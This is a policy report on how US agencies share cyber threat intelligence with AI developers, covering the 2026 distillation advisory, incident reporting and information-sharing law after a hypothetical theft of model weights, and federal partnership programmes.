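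| NSA exchanges with industry | Discussions with analysts about current threats | A defence contract, or an agreement with the NSA as an AI company |
| CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | Exercises, joint planning and shared warnings | Willingness to contribute information of its own |
| Classified briefings | A fuller account of the attacker and the evidence | Cleared staff, an approved room and a reason to know |

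Public advisories can be very detailed. On 26 August 2026, the FBI, the NSA and a US military hacking unit issued a 36-page advisory, *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure*. About 20 pages list indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attacker's presence, such as internet addresses. The agencies also provide the indicators as files that a company can load into its monitoring software.

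Some of the events in the advisory were already old when it came out. In May 2024, 27 months earlier, QTFY's tools took data from more than 300 organisations. The FBI may have told the victims privately much sooner. A company that wasn't told would need network logs from that month to check whether it was a victim, and one that keeps logs for 90 days would no longer have them. QTFY also switched its scanning system to a new domain name around December 2025, according to the FBI, NSA and CNMF, so a defender who blocked only the old name would have missed the later traffic.

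The example company is most likely to learn that it is a victim from the FBI. It needs no contract or clearance to be notified, but it cannot get this notification on demand, because agents call only if they find something. A company can also contact the FBI first. The agencies ask anyone reporting activity like QTFY's for the date, time and place, the equipment involved and a point of contact.

The NSA is harder to approach without a defence contract, but the presidential memorandum of June 2026 says the agency's partnerships with willing AI companies may include threat intelligence. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, announced in 2021, has already run AI exercises in which participants talk through an imagined attack, as CSET notes. CSET thinks the collaborative could share more intelligence with frontier developers, though after recent staff losses CISA may no longer have enough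 people to do this.

A classified briefing would give the example company the most detail, but the company might not be able to use it. An employee who learns a hostile address in the briefing cannot enter it into the company's ordinary firewall, because that would put classified information on an unclassified network. The company would also need a tearline to block the address. The briefing may still help with decisions that don't reveal what was learned, such as whether to spend next year's money on the weight store or on checking contractors.

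### The September 2026 advisory on distillation

The clearest public example of US agencies sending intelligence to AI developers concerns misuse by customers rather than theft by intruders. In a joint advisory of 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation, meaning training their models on the outputs of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies say the six companies took billions of tokens in millions of exchanges from at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

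"Billions of tokens" may be a small share of a model's training data. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, of which ten billion would be about 0.07 per cent. But a small set of worked answers can teach a model to reason after its main training, so the figures do not show whether distillation is central to these companies' work or a useful supplement. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy think tank IAPS, notes that training on a stronger model's outputs does not always improve a model.

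The claim about the Chinese government is also an inference. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies present no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the distillation. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day as lacking factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet.

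Some of the details the agencies give are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek used a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before several of those models existed. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which may explain some of the mismatch, but one listed model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out at the end of September 2025, after the stated period. The list for Moonshot seems to count one Google model twice, once under its nickname, Nano Banana. These inconsistencies are a reason not to rely on the lists for individual models, but they do not refute the main accusation, which several developers support from their own records.

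The account of how the companies got access is more useful to a defender. They used the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers that host the models, and aggregators that resell many models and automatically obscure who the user is. They also used "transfer stations", a grey market of proxies that get around the bans on Chinese customers. Some bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of engineers. When a provider blocked one path, software switched the requests to another. The companies also tested the quality of the answers to check whether a provider had tampered with them.

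### What the agencies advise

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that reach their maximum usage immediately, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. They also recommend that developers compare observations with cloud platforms, aggregators and each other, since a campaign spread over many providers may look small to each one.

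Distillers are hard to detect because large business customers behave in similar ways. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared the task to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack" (Michigan Public, 2026). Suppose the example company has a million accounts, of which 500 belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the distillers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 450 distillers and about 10,000 honest customers. If matching payment and network records with other providers cut the false alarm rate to 0.01 per cent and caught as many distillers, only about 100 honest customers would be flagged. The agencies' third recommendation may therefore matter most, but they do not say who should organise the sharing or how the law would protect companies that take part.

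Altering answers is riskier. According to SecureWorld, the agencies suggest reducing the depth of reasoning, using a different but correct line of reasoning, or changing the style, without telling the account holder. They want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any such changes. With the first detector, the example company would give worse answers to 22 honest customers for every distiller. Distillers who test for tampering may notice the changes, especially now that the method is public. The company would do better to alter answers only after an account matches another provider's records, and to cap the usage of suspicious accounts until then.

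### Where lawful distillation ends

Developers lawfully use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and they can permit others to do the same. The agencies object only to industrial-scale extraction that breaks a developer's terms of use and relies on disguised access. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* had similarly distinguished authorised from adversarial use in February 2026, and warned against discouraging authorised use.

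Breaking terms of use is legally distinct from theft. LawAI, a legal think tank, argues that trade secret protection is hard to claim for outputs that anyone with an account can obtain. It thinks the strongest claim would involve proxy accounts that let a distiller learn more than an ordinary customer could. The agencies make their own distinction less clear by listing GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, since OpenAI released that model for anyone to download and a company needs no false account to use it. For the example company, the practical test is whether a customer broke its terms or hid its identity, and a high volume of use does not prove either on its own.

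### How much was already public

Developers had published much of this more than six months before the advisory. Lawfare notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation attacks in February 2026, and that Google cited one involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic published the fullest report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), on 23 February. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and traced them to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

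Anthropic had already reported several of the details in the agencies' account, including prompts that made Claude write out its reasoning step by step and MiniMax's redirection of nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Readers cannot tell whether the agencies confirmed these details independently or repeated them. If they repeated them, the two accounts amount to one piece of evidence on these points. The agencies discuss DeepSeek at the greatest length, although it made only about 150,000 of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, or roughly 1 per cent, while MiniMax made about 13 million.

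The White House had also made the general accusation in April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the administration planned to share intelligence on the campaigns, including their tactics, with AI companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. Officials may have briefed the larger developers privately before September.

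The public advisory added three more companies, a list of targeted models from four developers, and four techniques missing from the standard catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One technique uses software to automatically strip identifying data from requests. Anthropic probably learned little from the advisory about its own attackers, though it may have learned more about what they were doing elsewhere. A smaller developer without its own investigators would have learned more.

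Governments also have a relatively small advantage on distillation, because much of the evidence is in developers' own logs. Spies are more useful for learning what happens outside those logs, such as who runs the transfer stations or what Chinese managers ordered. The advisory's official attribution may matter more in foreign policy. In April a House committee advanced a bill that would publicly list those responsible for such campaigns and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

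### What NSM-25 promised

In National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), signed on 24 October 2024, the Biden administration had promised developers intelligence on a much wider range of threats. According to a White House fact sheet issued the same day, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), the memorandum made foreign operations against the American AI sector a top-tier intelligence priority. It also directed agencies to give AI developers the "timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information" they needed to keep their inventions secure, the fact sheet said.

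The memorandum's public text is weaker. Its section on foreign intelligence threats calls for helping companies "as necessary" and sets no deadline for warning a developer. In that section, the White House gave officials 90 days to review the government's intelligence priorities and recommend improvements, and gave agencies 180 days to list the most plausible ways for foreign actors to disrupt or compromise the AI supply chain. Elsewhere, it directed security agencies to publish unclassified guidance on known AI threats "where appropriate". A classified annex may go further.

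The 90-day period ended on 22 January 2025, two days after President Trump took office. Little is publicly known about how much of the work agencies did, and it is unclear from the advisories they have published since whether NSM-25 contributed to them. In June 2026 the White House rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance.

The replacement, NSPM-11, directs the intelligence agencies to prioritize foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten the United States. NSM-25 had called for better identification of foreign threats to American AI. The two tasks overlap, since studying a rival's new model may reveal that its makers stole a method. But an agency could learn a lot about Chinese AI chips without discovering who is planning to break into the example company. NSPM-11 also provides that it creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it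 if the government failed to warn it of a threat.

### How much agencies can share

Agencies have good reason to withhold some of what they know, because a warning can expose its source. An agency gains by sending a warning if *b* > *q* × *S*, where *b* is the harm the warning would prevent on average, *q* is the chance that it exposes the source, and *S* is the value of the intelligence the source would still produce. Suppose the full warning about the cooling firm would prevent $100 million of harm, the source is worth $1 billion, and the chance of exposure is 30 per cent. The expected loss is $300 million, so the agency should withhold the warning. A tearline might prevent only $30 million of harm but have a 2 per cent chance of exposing the source. The expected loss would then be $20 million, so the agency should send it.

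Nobody can measure well the harm from losing an intelligence source or the harm from a theft that a warning might prevent. The agency has a reason to lean towards silence, because it bears the loss of the source, while the theft harms the company and the public. But silence may also help other developers, since losing the source could mean fewer warnings for them later. A company asking for one warning is unlikely to consider this.

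CSET's proposal that agencies share what they know about running secure facilities avoids part of this conflict, because such advice need not reveal whom the agencies are spying on. The advice also goes out of date slowly. The example company could follow it by restricting every contractor's remote login, which would stop the hackers without anyone mentioning the cooling firm. But a company cannot take every precaution, and it cannot learn from advice about good practice which one it currently needs.

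Agencies can be more open when their evidence comes from less sensitive sources. The FBI, NSA and CNMF based their QTFY advisory on incident response and investigation, methods that hackers already expect. This may be why they could name companies, domains and dates. An agency that first learns of an attack from a spy can look for the same facts in a victim's logs and publish those instead. This protects the spy, but it takes time and requires a victim willing to help.

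CSET also wants developers and agencies to share information with each other, since developers see attacks that agencies do not. In February 2026, Anthropic was already sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. A developer that shares such evidence may get more specific answers, because officials can discuss the company's own data without revealing a source.

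### Judging a warning

The example company will have little influence over what agencies send, but it can record whether the warnings help. For each warning, the security lead could note when the reported activity took place, when the warning arrived, what staff could search for and what they changed. The results would differ for the two 2026 advisories.

| Question | QTFY advisory, August | Distillation advisory, September |
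|---|---|---|
| How recent is the activity? | The latest scan is from June 2026, the large theft from May 2024 | It runs to mid-2026, though some details were public in February |
| Can staff search for it? | Yes, with ready-made lists of indicators | Partly, after turning patterns of behaviour into rules for the company's own data |
| What might the company change? | Blocked addresses, updates to exposed devices | Checks on new accounts, limits on suspicious ones |

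A specific warning can still be irrelevant. QTFY mainly targeted public bodies and critical infrastructure, so the example company might load every address and find no matches. WaterISAC (2026), which passes warnings to American water utilities, circulated the distillation advisory two days after publication but noted that it was outside the sector's usual concerns. Staff who receive many such alerts may start to skim them, so the security lead should also count the hours they spend on warnings that lead to no action.

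It can be hard to judge whether a warning changed a company's defences. In October 2024 OpenAI reported that an unnamed but credible source had tipped it off about a suspected Chinese group sending malicious emails to its staff. OpenAI contacted the employees and found that its existing filters had kept the messages out of their company accounts. The tip did not stop a break-in, but a fair record would credit it with helping OpenAI learn who was interested in its staff and that a particular defence worked.

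The security lead should also ask what the company would have done without the warning. If staff had already planned to replace the cooling firm's password the next week, the warning gave the company seven extra days, which could be decisive or useless depending on when the hackers planned to use the password. Telling the agency about such results would help it with the next warning. An official who removed the firm's name to protect a source may otherwise never learn that the company spent those seven days checking the wrong contractors.

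## Reporting incidents and sharing warnings with other developers

A developer that finds an intruder in its network has evidence that the FBI, CISA and even its competitors could use. Suppose an alert goes off at the example company at two in the morning on Tuesday 8 December 2026. A server that stores model weights has been sending data to an unknown outside address at 80 megabits a second for nine hours. It has sent about 324 gigabytes, roughly a third of a 1-terabyte weight file. But a thief who first compressed the weights to 4 bits each would need only 250 gigabytes, so somebody may already have a working model.

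The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three tasks that people often confuse. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority, usually because a law requires it. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange of warnings. The same facts can have different legal protection depending on which of these a developer is doing.

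### The first hour

The thief could copy another 36 gigabytes every hour, so the night engineer immediately cuts the server's outside connection. Investigators sometimes prefer to watch an intruder for a while, but here that would let the thief copy the rest of the file. The engineer leaves the server on because its memory may hold traces of the attack that a shutdown would erase. Staff then phone each other instead of using the company's chat channels, which the intruder may be reading.

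The security lead's first outside call is to the company's FBI contact. If the unknown address belongs to a server rented in the United States, agents can require the hosting firm to preserve its records for 90 days, which the company can only request, while they seek a court order to read them. Agents with a warrant could also seize the server, but the thief would probably move the file before they arrived, since sending 324 gigabytes at 10 gigabits a second takes about four minutes.

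Calling the landlord is more delicate because, although its cameras and door records may show who entered the server room, one of its technicians may be the thief. The security lead could ask one of the landlord's senior managers to keep all recordings from the past month, and explain why later.

At this point the company probably has no legal duty to tell anyone. Military suppliers must report intrusions to the defence department within 72 hours, but the company has no defence contract. State breach laws protect customers' personal data and don't cover weights. If the company were listed on a US stock exchange, it would have to disclose the incident publicly within four business days of deciding that it was material to investors. Its most urgent duties may come from private contracts. Customers and insurers often demand notice within a few days, and a company that notifies its insurer late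 can lose its payout.

### What CISA can do with a report

Companies can voluntarily report attacks on AI systems, and flaws in them, to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, describes how to report, which protections cover the information, and what CISA does on receiving it. CISA wrote the playbook for partners in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative and asks them to build it into their response plans. Other companies can apply to join the collaborative by email, preferably before an incident.

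A useful first report from the example company would give the unknown address, the time and speed of the transfer, the systems involved, and how staff noticed it. CISA could compare these details with reports from other victims and warn its partners without naming the company. The company would have to choose a Traffic Light Protocol marking for its report. A less restrictive marking would help more defenders but also make the thief more likely to hear about the report.

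The playbook is a procedure for exchanging information, and it doesn't guarantee that CISA will send anyone to help a company that follows it. According to Horizon's figures, CISA has lost about a third of its staff since publishing the playbook. Cybersecurity Dive reported that in February 2026 the agency was working with its parent department to fill its "depleted ranks".

A loss of that size can slow a response service by much more than a third. Suppose, using invented figures, that CISA's responders were busy 60 per cent of the time before the cuts. If a third of them leave and calls arrive at the same rate, the rest are busy 90 per cent of the time. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from call to completion is 1/(*c* − *a*), where *c* is the number of jobs the team can finish in a day and *a* is the number that arrive. If *c* falls from 1 to 2/3 and *a* stays at 0.6, that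 time rises from 2.5 days to 15. The cuts may have spared responders, however. CISA would also handle the most urgent cases first, so a hospital that has lost its computers would probably go ahead of a developer that has lost a file.

Geller (2026) reported in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* that in September 2026 CISA's acting chief wanted to hire general infrastructure experts instead of advisers for particular sectors. This might help AI companies slightly, since AI is not an official critical infrastructure sector and has no sector adviser. Johnson (2026) explained in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that a report published in August proposed making AI an official sector, with CISA as lead agency, which would make a range of federal services available.

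CISA's role in AI security is also uncertain. The White House left it out of public discussions of the president's new AI task force, and experts quoted in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. In November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). These organizations are possible victims of attacks using a stolen model, but encouraging them to report would not give the model's developer anyone new to call. The example company should therefore pay a private response firm in advance rather than rely on help from CISA.

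### The 2015 Act and its expiry date

The company's lawyers will want to know whether the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (called CISA 2015, but separate from the agency CISA) still applies. It was in force on 8 December 2026, but only until Friday 11 December, the fourth day of the example company's incident. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that a spending bill introduced in the House on 8 December would extend the act to 19 March 2027.

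The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that, for security purposes, share defences against an attack or technical signs of it, including hostile addresses, the attackers' methods and a description of what they took. A company must first remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists protections including limits on liability, an exemption from public-records requests, and a rule that sharing does not waive legal privilege. The Act also shields exchanges between competitors from antitrust law, and stops agencies from using what they receive to regulate a company's lawful activities.

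The Act's protection from lawsuits has two limits that are easy to miss during an incident. When a company shares information with the federal government, the protection generally applies only if the company uses the channel that CISA runs. A company that calls the FBI first has most of the Act's other protections but not this one, so the security lead should also send the technical details through CISA's channel. The company can then discuss those details with FBI agents under the same protection. The Act also covers only lawsuits over the sharing, so a customer could still sue the company for failing to secure its servers.

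The Act covers theft more clearly than distillation, because its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. That exclusion may not apply to a distiller that uses a business account or a false identity, but a cautious lawyer could still hesitate to rely on the Act. That would discourage developers from comparing suspicious accounts, which the NSA, CISA and FBI urged them to do in September.

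Congress has renewed the Act for short periods since it first expired on 30 September 2025. The first renewal, that November, lasted until 30 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*. In February, Congress renewed the Act until the end of September and backdated the renewal to the original expiry, as *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains. A stopgap spending bill then extended the Act to 11 December.

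The Trump administration wants to renew the cyber threat-sharing law for several years, and banks, utilities and other industries have asked for a renewal to 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, Roll Call reported in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul will give up the chair when Democrats take over the Senate in January, which may make a longer renewal easier.

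### If the Act lapses on the fourth day

Companies could still legally share information after a lapse, but the Act would not protect new exchanges, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explained after the first expiry. Information shared before that expiry kept its protection. The example company therefore has a good reason to send what it knows by Friday rather than wait for a complete account. Congress might backdate the next renewal too, but the company's lawyers could not count on that when deciding what to send on Saturday.

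Sharing a simple warning carries little antitrust risk. Even before the Act existed, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of technical threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A shared list of suspected distillers is riskier, because several developers refusing the same customer can look like a boycott.

The liability from sharing network records is harder to judge. The records often contain customers' details, and a customer could claim that sending them to an agency or a competitor broke a privacy law or a contract. A careful engineer can remove most of those details, but that takes time during an emergency.

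Without the Act, a journalist or competitor could also request the company's report under public-records law. The agency could still withhold confidential business information under an older exemption, but only if officials, and perhaps a judge, agreed that it applied. If the company's lawyers had commissioned the investigation, giving the findings to the agency might also let opponents in a later lawsuit demand to see them.

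A lapse may do the most harm by delaying warnings. Once the engineer cuts the connection, the hackers know that somebody has noticed them, and they may start abandoning their servers. If half of the servers go out of use each day, about 97 per cent of the addresses on a list sent after one hour will still be in use. If the lawyers hold the list for two days, only a quarter will be.

### Warning other developers

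Hackers who breach one AI developer may also be inside another's network, and the second developer could start searching for them within minutes of a warning call. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of threats and incidents second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among their priorities for AI security.

The main private arrangement is a voluntary agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers flaws in models and their safeguards, threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, and dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. The example company's discovery would fit the second category. The Forum limits what members may do with the information they receive. A member could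 search its own logs for the unknown address, but it could not use news of the theft to time a product launch.

The example company is outside the agreement, as are Mistral and xAI, which makes Grok. The company could phone a member's security team, but without the protection of the Forum's confidentiality rules or the use of its secure file-exchange system. In February 2026 the Forum planned to pilot sharing with other frontier developers, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Three months later it was still working on the expansion and was exploring how to share with governments.

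Members have used the agreement to share information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and safety procedures, and the Forum credits these exchanges with concrete improvements at member companies. However, the Forum has not said how many exchanges have taken place or described any case in which one member warned another about an attempted theft. Its examples are mostly about misuse of models, which several companies can study without urgency. They are weak evidence of how the agreement would work in an emergency, when one member would have to admit to its competitors that someone had broken in.

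The 2015 Act may also not cover some of what members exchange. Its antitrust protection probably does not extend to a finding that a model can help design a pathogen, because such a finding is not a sign of a cyberattack. In June 2026, Meserole, who heads the Forum, asked for clear guidance on what developers can share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies volunteer to the government.

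### The unfinished AI-ISAC

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) lets firms in one sector exchange warnings. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the Department of Homeland Security to set one up for AI with CAISI and the White House's cyber director. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector, and would share information about AI-related threats across all critical infrastructure. It could give developers outside the Forum a regular way to warn others.

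The centre does not appear to have opened by early December 2026. In February, Nick Andersen, then head of cybersecurity at CISA, called the plan "a pre-decisional memo", according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He had no launch date. He said officials wanted to avoid duplicating private groups and hoped to design the centre well enough that industry would not create a parallel one.

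By then, a private body had been using the name AI-ISAC since October 2025. Joining it does not make a company a member of the government's centre, which was still at the draft stage. Anyone at the example company who finds an "AI-ISAC" online should check who runs it, what happens to submitted data and which agencies receive it before sending details of a theft.

In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, the IT-ISAC, which serves technology companies, argued that the government did not need a new centre. It pointed out that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up an ISAC for phishing. The IT-ISAC already has forums where members discuss AI threats, and trusted ways to exchange sensitive information with agencies. It said nothing prevented officials from immediately sharing any intelligence they had about AI-driven attacks.

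The argument is persuasive for a bank or a water company worried about AI-written malware, but weaker for a developer whose weights someone has stolen. Few IT-ISAC members have anything comparable to lose, and most could not use a warning about weight servers. A small group within the IT-ISAC could solve that problem, probably sooner than a new institution could. Meserole made a similar case for building on existing channels. Both organisations would gain influence if the government took their advice, but the record since July 2025 supports their point about speed. The example company could apply to the IT-ISAC this month but cannot yet apply to the government's centre.

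### A council without the old legal protection

CISA has one new forum, ANCHOR-CI, which it announced in July 2026. This set of advisory councils replaced a system the government had dismantled 15 months earlier, and it will run for two years unless the homeland security secretary extends it. One type of council is for industries that do not fit the traditional sectors or that span several of them, according to Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*. AI developers would fit there better than anywhere else in the framework.

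Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* explains that the previous system gave participants liability protections and the new charter does not. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's security chief, noted that industry leaders had relied on those protections to talk candidly about their weaknesses. While it remains in force, the 2015 Act would still cover a hostile network address read out at a council meeting, but it would be much less likely to cover a company's admission that, to save money, it had postponed fixing the servers that store its model weights.

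That omission probably matters little when a theft occurs, because no one would call an advisory council for help. It matters more in the months before and after, when developers could compare mistakes and plan a joint response. A company will send someone to listen but say little if it expects a regulator or a competitor's lawyer to learn what it said.

### What California and New York would require

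California's SB 53 gives every frontier developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Frontier developers are defined by the computing power they use in training, so the example company could have this duty whatever its revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes it as a duty of large developers, but the statute limits only the fines to them.

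According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the law counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Lawmakers added that condition in late amendments, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The example company has lost up to 324 gigabytes, but nobody is known to have been hurt, so it has nothing to report in this category.

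A theft could also count under the heading for harm from a catastrophe. The law sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a cyberattack that a model carries out largely on its own. If thieves used the stolen model to shut down a payment network and caused $2 billion in losses, the developer might have to report it even if nobody was injured. The law also sets a 24-hour deadline for critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft that only threatens people does not seem to trigger this deadline, because the event must already be a critical safety incident.

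The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went much further. Unauthorised access to weights itself counted as a reportable safety incident if it suggested that the model could cause critical harm, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. The amended definition also requires death or injury, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

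| Law | When the clock starts | Deadline | Must a developer report a theft that has hurt nobody? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days | No, unless it leads to a catastrophe such as $1 billion in damage |
| New York RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | The developer learns of an incident, or of facts that make one likely | 72 hours | Yes, if it suggests that the model could cause critical harm |
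| New York RAISE, as amended, from 1 January 2027 | The developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | No, with a similar exception for catastrophes |

When a reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Under New York's original wording, the example company would have had to report by about two in the morning on 11 December. Under the amended wording, the 72 hours run from the developer's own determination, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). If investigators took 14 days to establish what had happened, the New York report could be due on day 17. The California report would be due on day 15 if its deadline ran from the first alert.

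Reports under either law can be short. New York asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, according to GovBuddy's *SB 53*. Neither law entitles the developer to any help. New York's reports go to a new office in its financial regulator, which is unlikely to have staff who can trace a foreign intelligence service.

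A federal rule might cover what the states leave out. A 2022 law requires CISA to write a rule making critical infrastructure companies report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. CISA's 2024 proposal was broad enough to include many technology companies, and a substantial loss of confidential data would have to be reported even if it injured no one. Companies have no duty to report under the law until the rule is final. It was still unfinished in February 2026, when Andersen hoped for an announcement within weeks. The security lead should check whether the rule has since come out and whether it covers the company.

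### Whether a theft alone should be reportable

The Frontier Model Forum makes a reasonable argument for narrow definitions. It warns that broad definitions produce so many reports that officials miss the serious ones, and that short deadlines encourage companies to report before they understand what happened. It also argues that warnings exchanged in an information-sharing group should not trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less. The Forum has an interest in the outcome, since its members would have to comply with any broader duty, but the same problems have arisen in other industries.

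The argument about volume is weak for weights. No theft of weights from a frontier developer by intruders has been publicly confirmed, so a duty to report confirmed thefts would produce few reports. A duty to report suspected thefts could produce many more, because a developer may see dozens of odd transfers a year that turn out to be backups. A law could require a report only when there is evidence that a usable share of the weights has left the company's control. The example company would meet that threshold on the first morning, since 324 gigabytes is enough for a complete compressed copy.

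An injury requirement also delays the report until it is least useful. By 23 December, the fifteenth day, the company's investigators may know how the thief got in, and the FBI may have linked the address to a known group. If nobody has been hurt, the company can choose not to tell either state. If a hospital patient dies in March after an attack run with the stolen model, the theft will then become a critical safety incident. But the evidence will be in the hospital's network, so the company may never learn that it must report the theft.

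## Getting hands-on technical help from security agencies

Guidance, warnings and incident reports leave the security work to the example company's own staff, but government specialists can sometimes do part of it themselves. They can scan a company's servers, filter its traffic, or break into its network with permission and explain how they got in. Agencies already do this for some military suppliers and infrastructure operators, and section 4(c) of NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, offers AI developers something similar.

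In that section, the White House told the defence secretary, the energy secretary, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies" within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. The partnerships are meant to run through the NSA's AI Security Center and help secure the most advanced American AI, including from malicious distillation.

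The memorandum commits the government to very little. It refers to "willing" developers, so none has to take part. Officials must develop partnerships, but the six kinds of help are only things these "may include", so officials can leave out any of them. A few briefings a year for two companies might be enough to comply. The work also depends on funding from Congress. The memorandum doesn't define which AI counts as "most cutting-edge", so the agencies can decide whether the example company's models qualify.

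### The six kinds of help in section 4(c)

The first item on the list is threat intelligence. A partner could learn more than a reader of public advisories because it could ask the agency questions. If the NSA warned that attackers were interested in data centre suppliers, the example company could send a list of its contractors and ask which ones to check first.

"Joint AI red-team exercises" could mean several things. Red-teaming is an authorised attack to find weaknesses. AI companies often use the term for attempts to make a model give dangerous answers, but it could also mean using AI to attack an ordinary network, or attacking a developer's network to see whether the weights can be stolen. Only the last would test how well the example company protects its weights, so its security lead should confirm which kind is meant before agreeing to anything.

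The agencies may also help with personnel vetting, though the memorandum doesn't say what checks they would run or on whom.

Joint research is for security problems "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". Suppose a tamper-resistant device that limits how fast data can leave a rack of AI chips would cost $60 million to design and save each of six developers $15 million. No developer would pay for it alone, but the six would save $90 million in total, so they could split the cost without government money. Officials can therefore help most when a design depends on secret knowledge of how attackers defeat such devices.

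There is a precedent for joint research with the Energy Department. In 2025 Anthropic and the department's nuclear security agency announced a filter they had built together to detect conversations about making nuclear weapons. The filter can stop a customer from misusing the model, but it would not stop a thief who had copied the weights, because the thief could run the model without it.

The fifth item, better physical and cyber security for data centres, is harder to arrange for a company that leases its data centre space. The landlord may have other tenants who don't want government inspectors near their machines. If the landlord refused, the example company couldn't get this help even if it wanted it. A clause on government security visits would be easier to negotiate before signing a lease than afterwards.

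The last of the six items is technical support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners". It is the most concrete, because the NSA already runs the services it refers to. But the support could differ from those services, and the memorandum does not add AI developers to the list of companies that qualify for them.

### What agencies have done since June

The clearest public result is the distillation advisory that the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued on 8 September 2026. It came out within the 120 days and deals with the only threat that section 4(c) names. However, anyone can download it, and the agencies could have written it without partnering with any developer.

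On 4 October, the day after the deadline, the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and one of the four officials responsible for the partnerships, leads it. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that its members also include the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The task force could help agencies with another duty in section 4(c), to coordinate their approaches to companies "when practicable". But neither report connects the task force to that section, and the date may be a coincidence.

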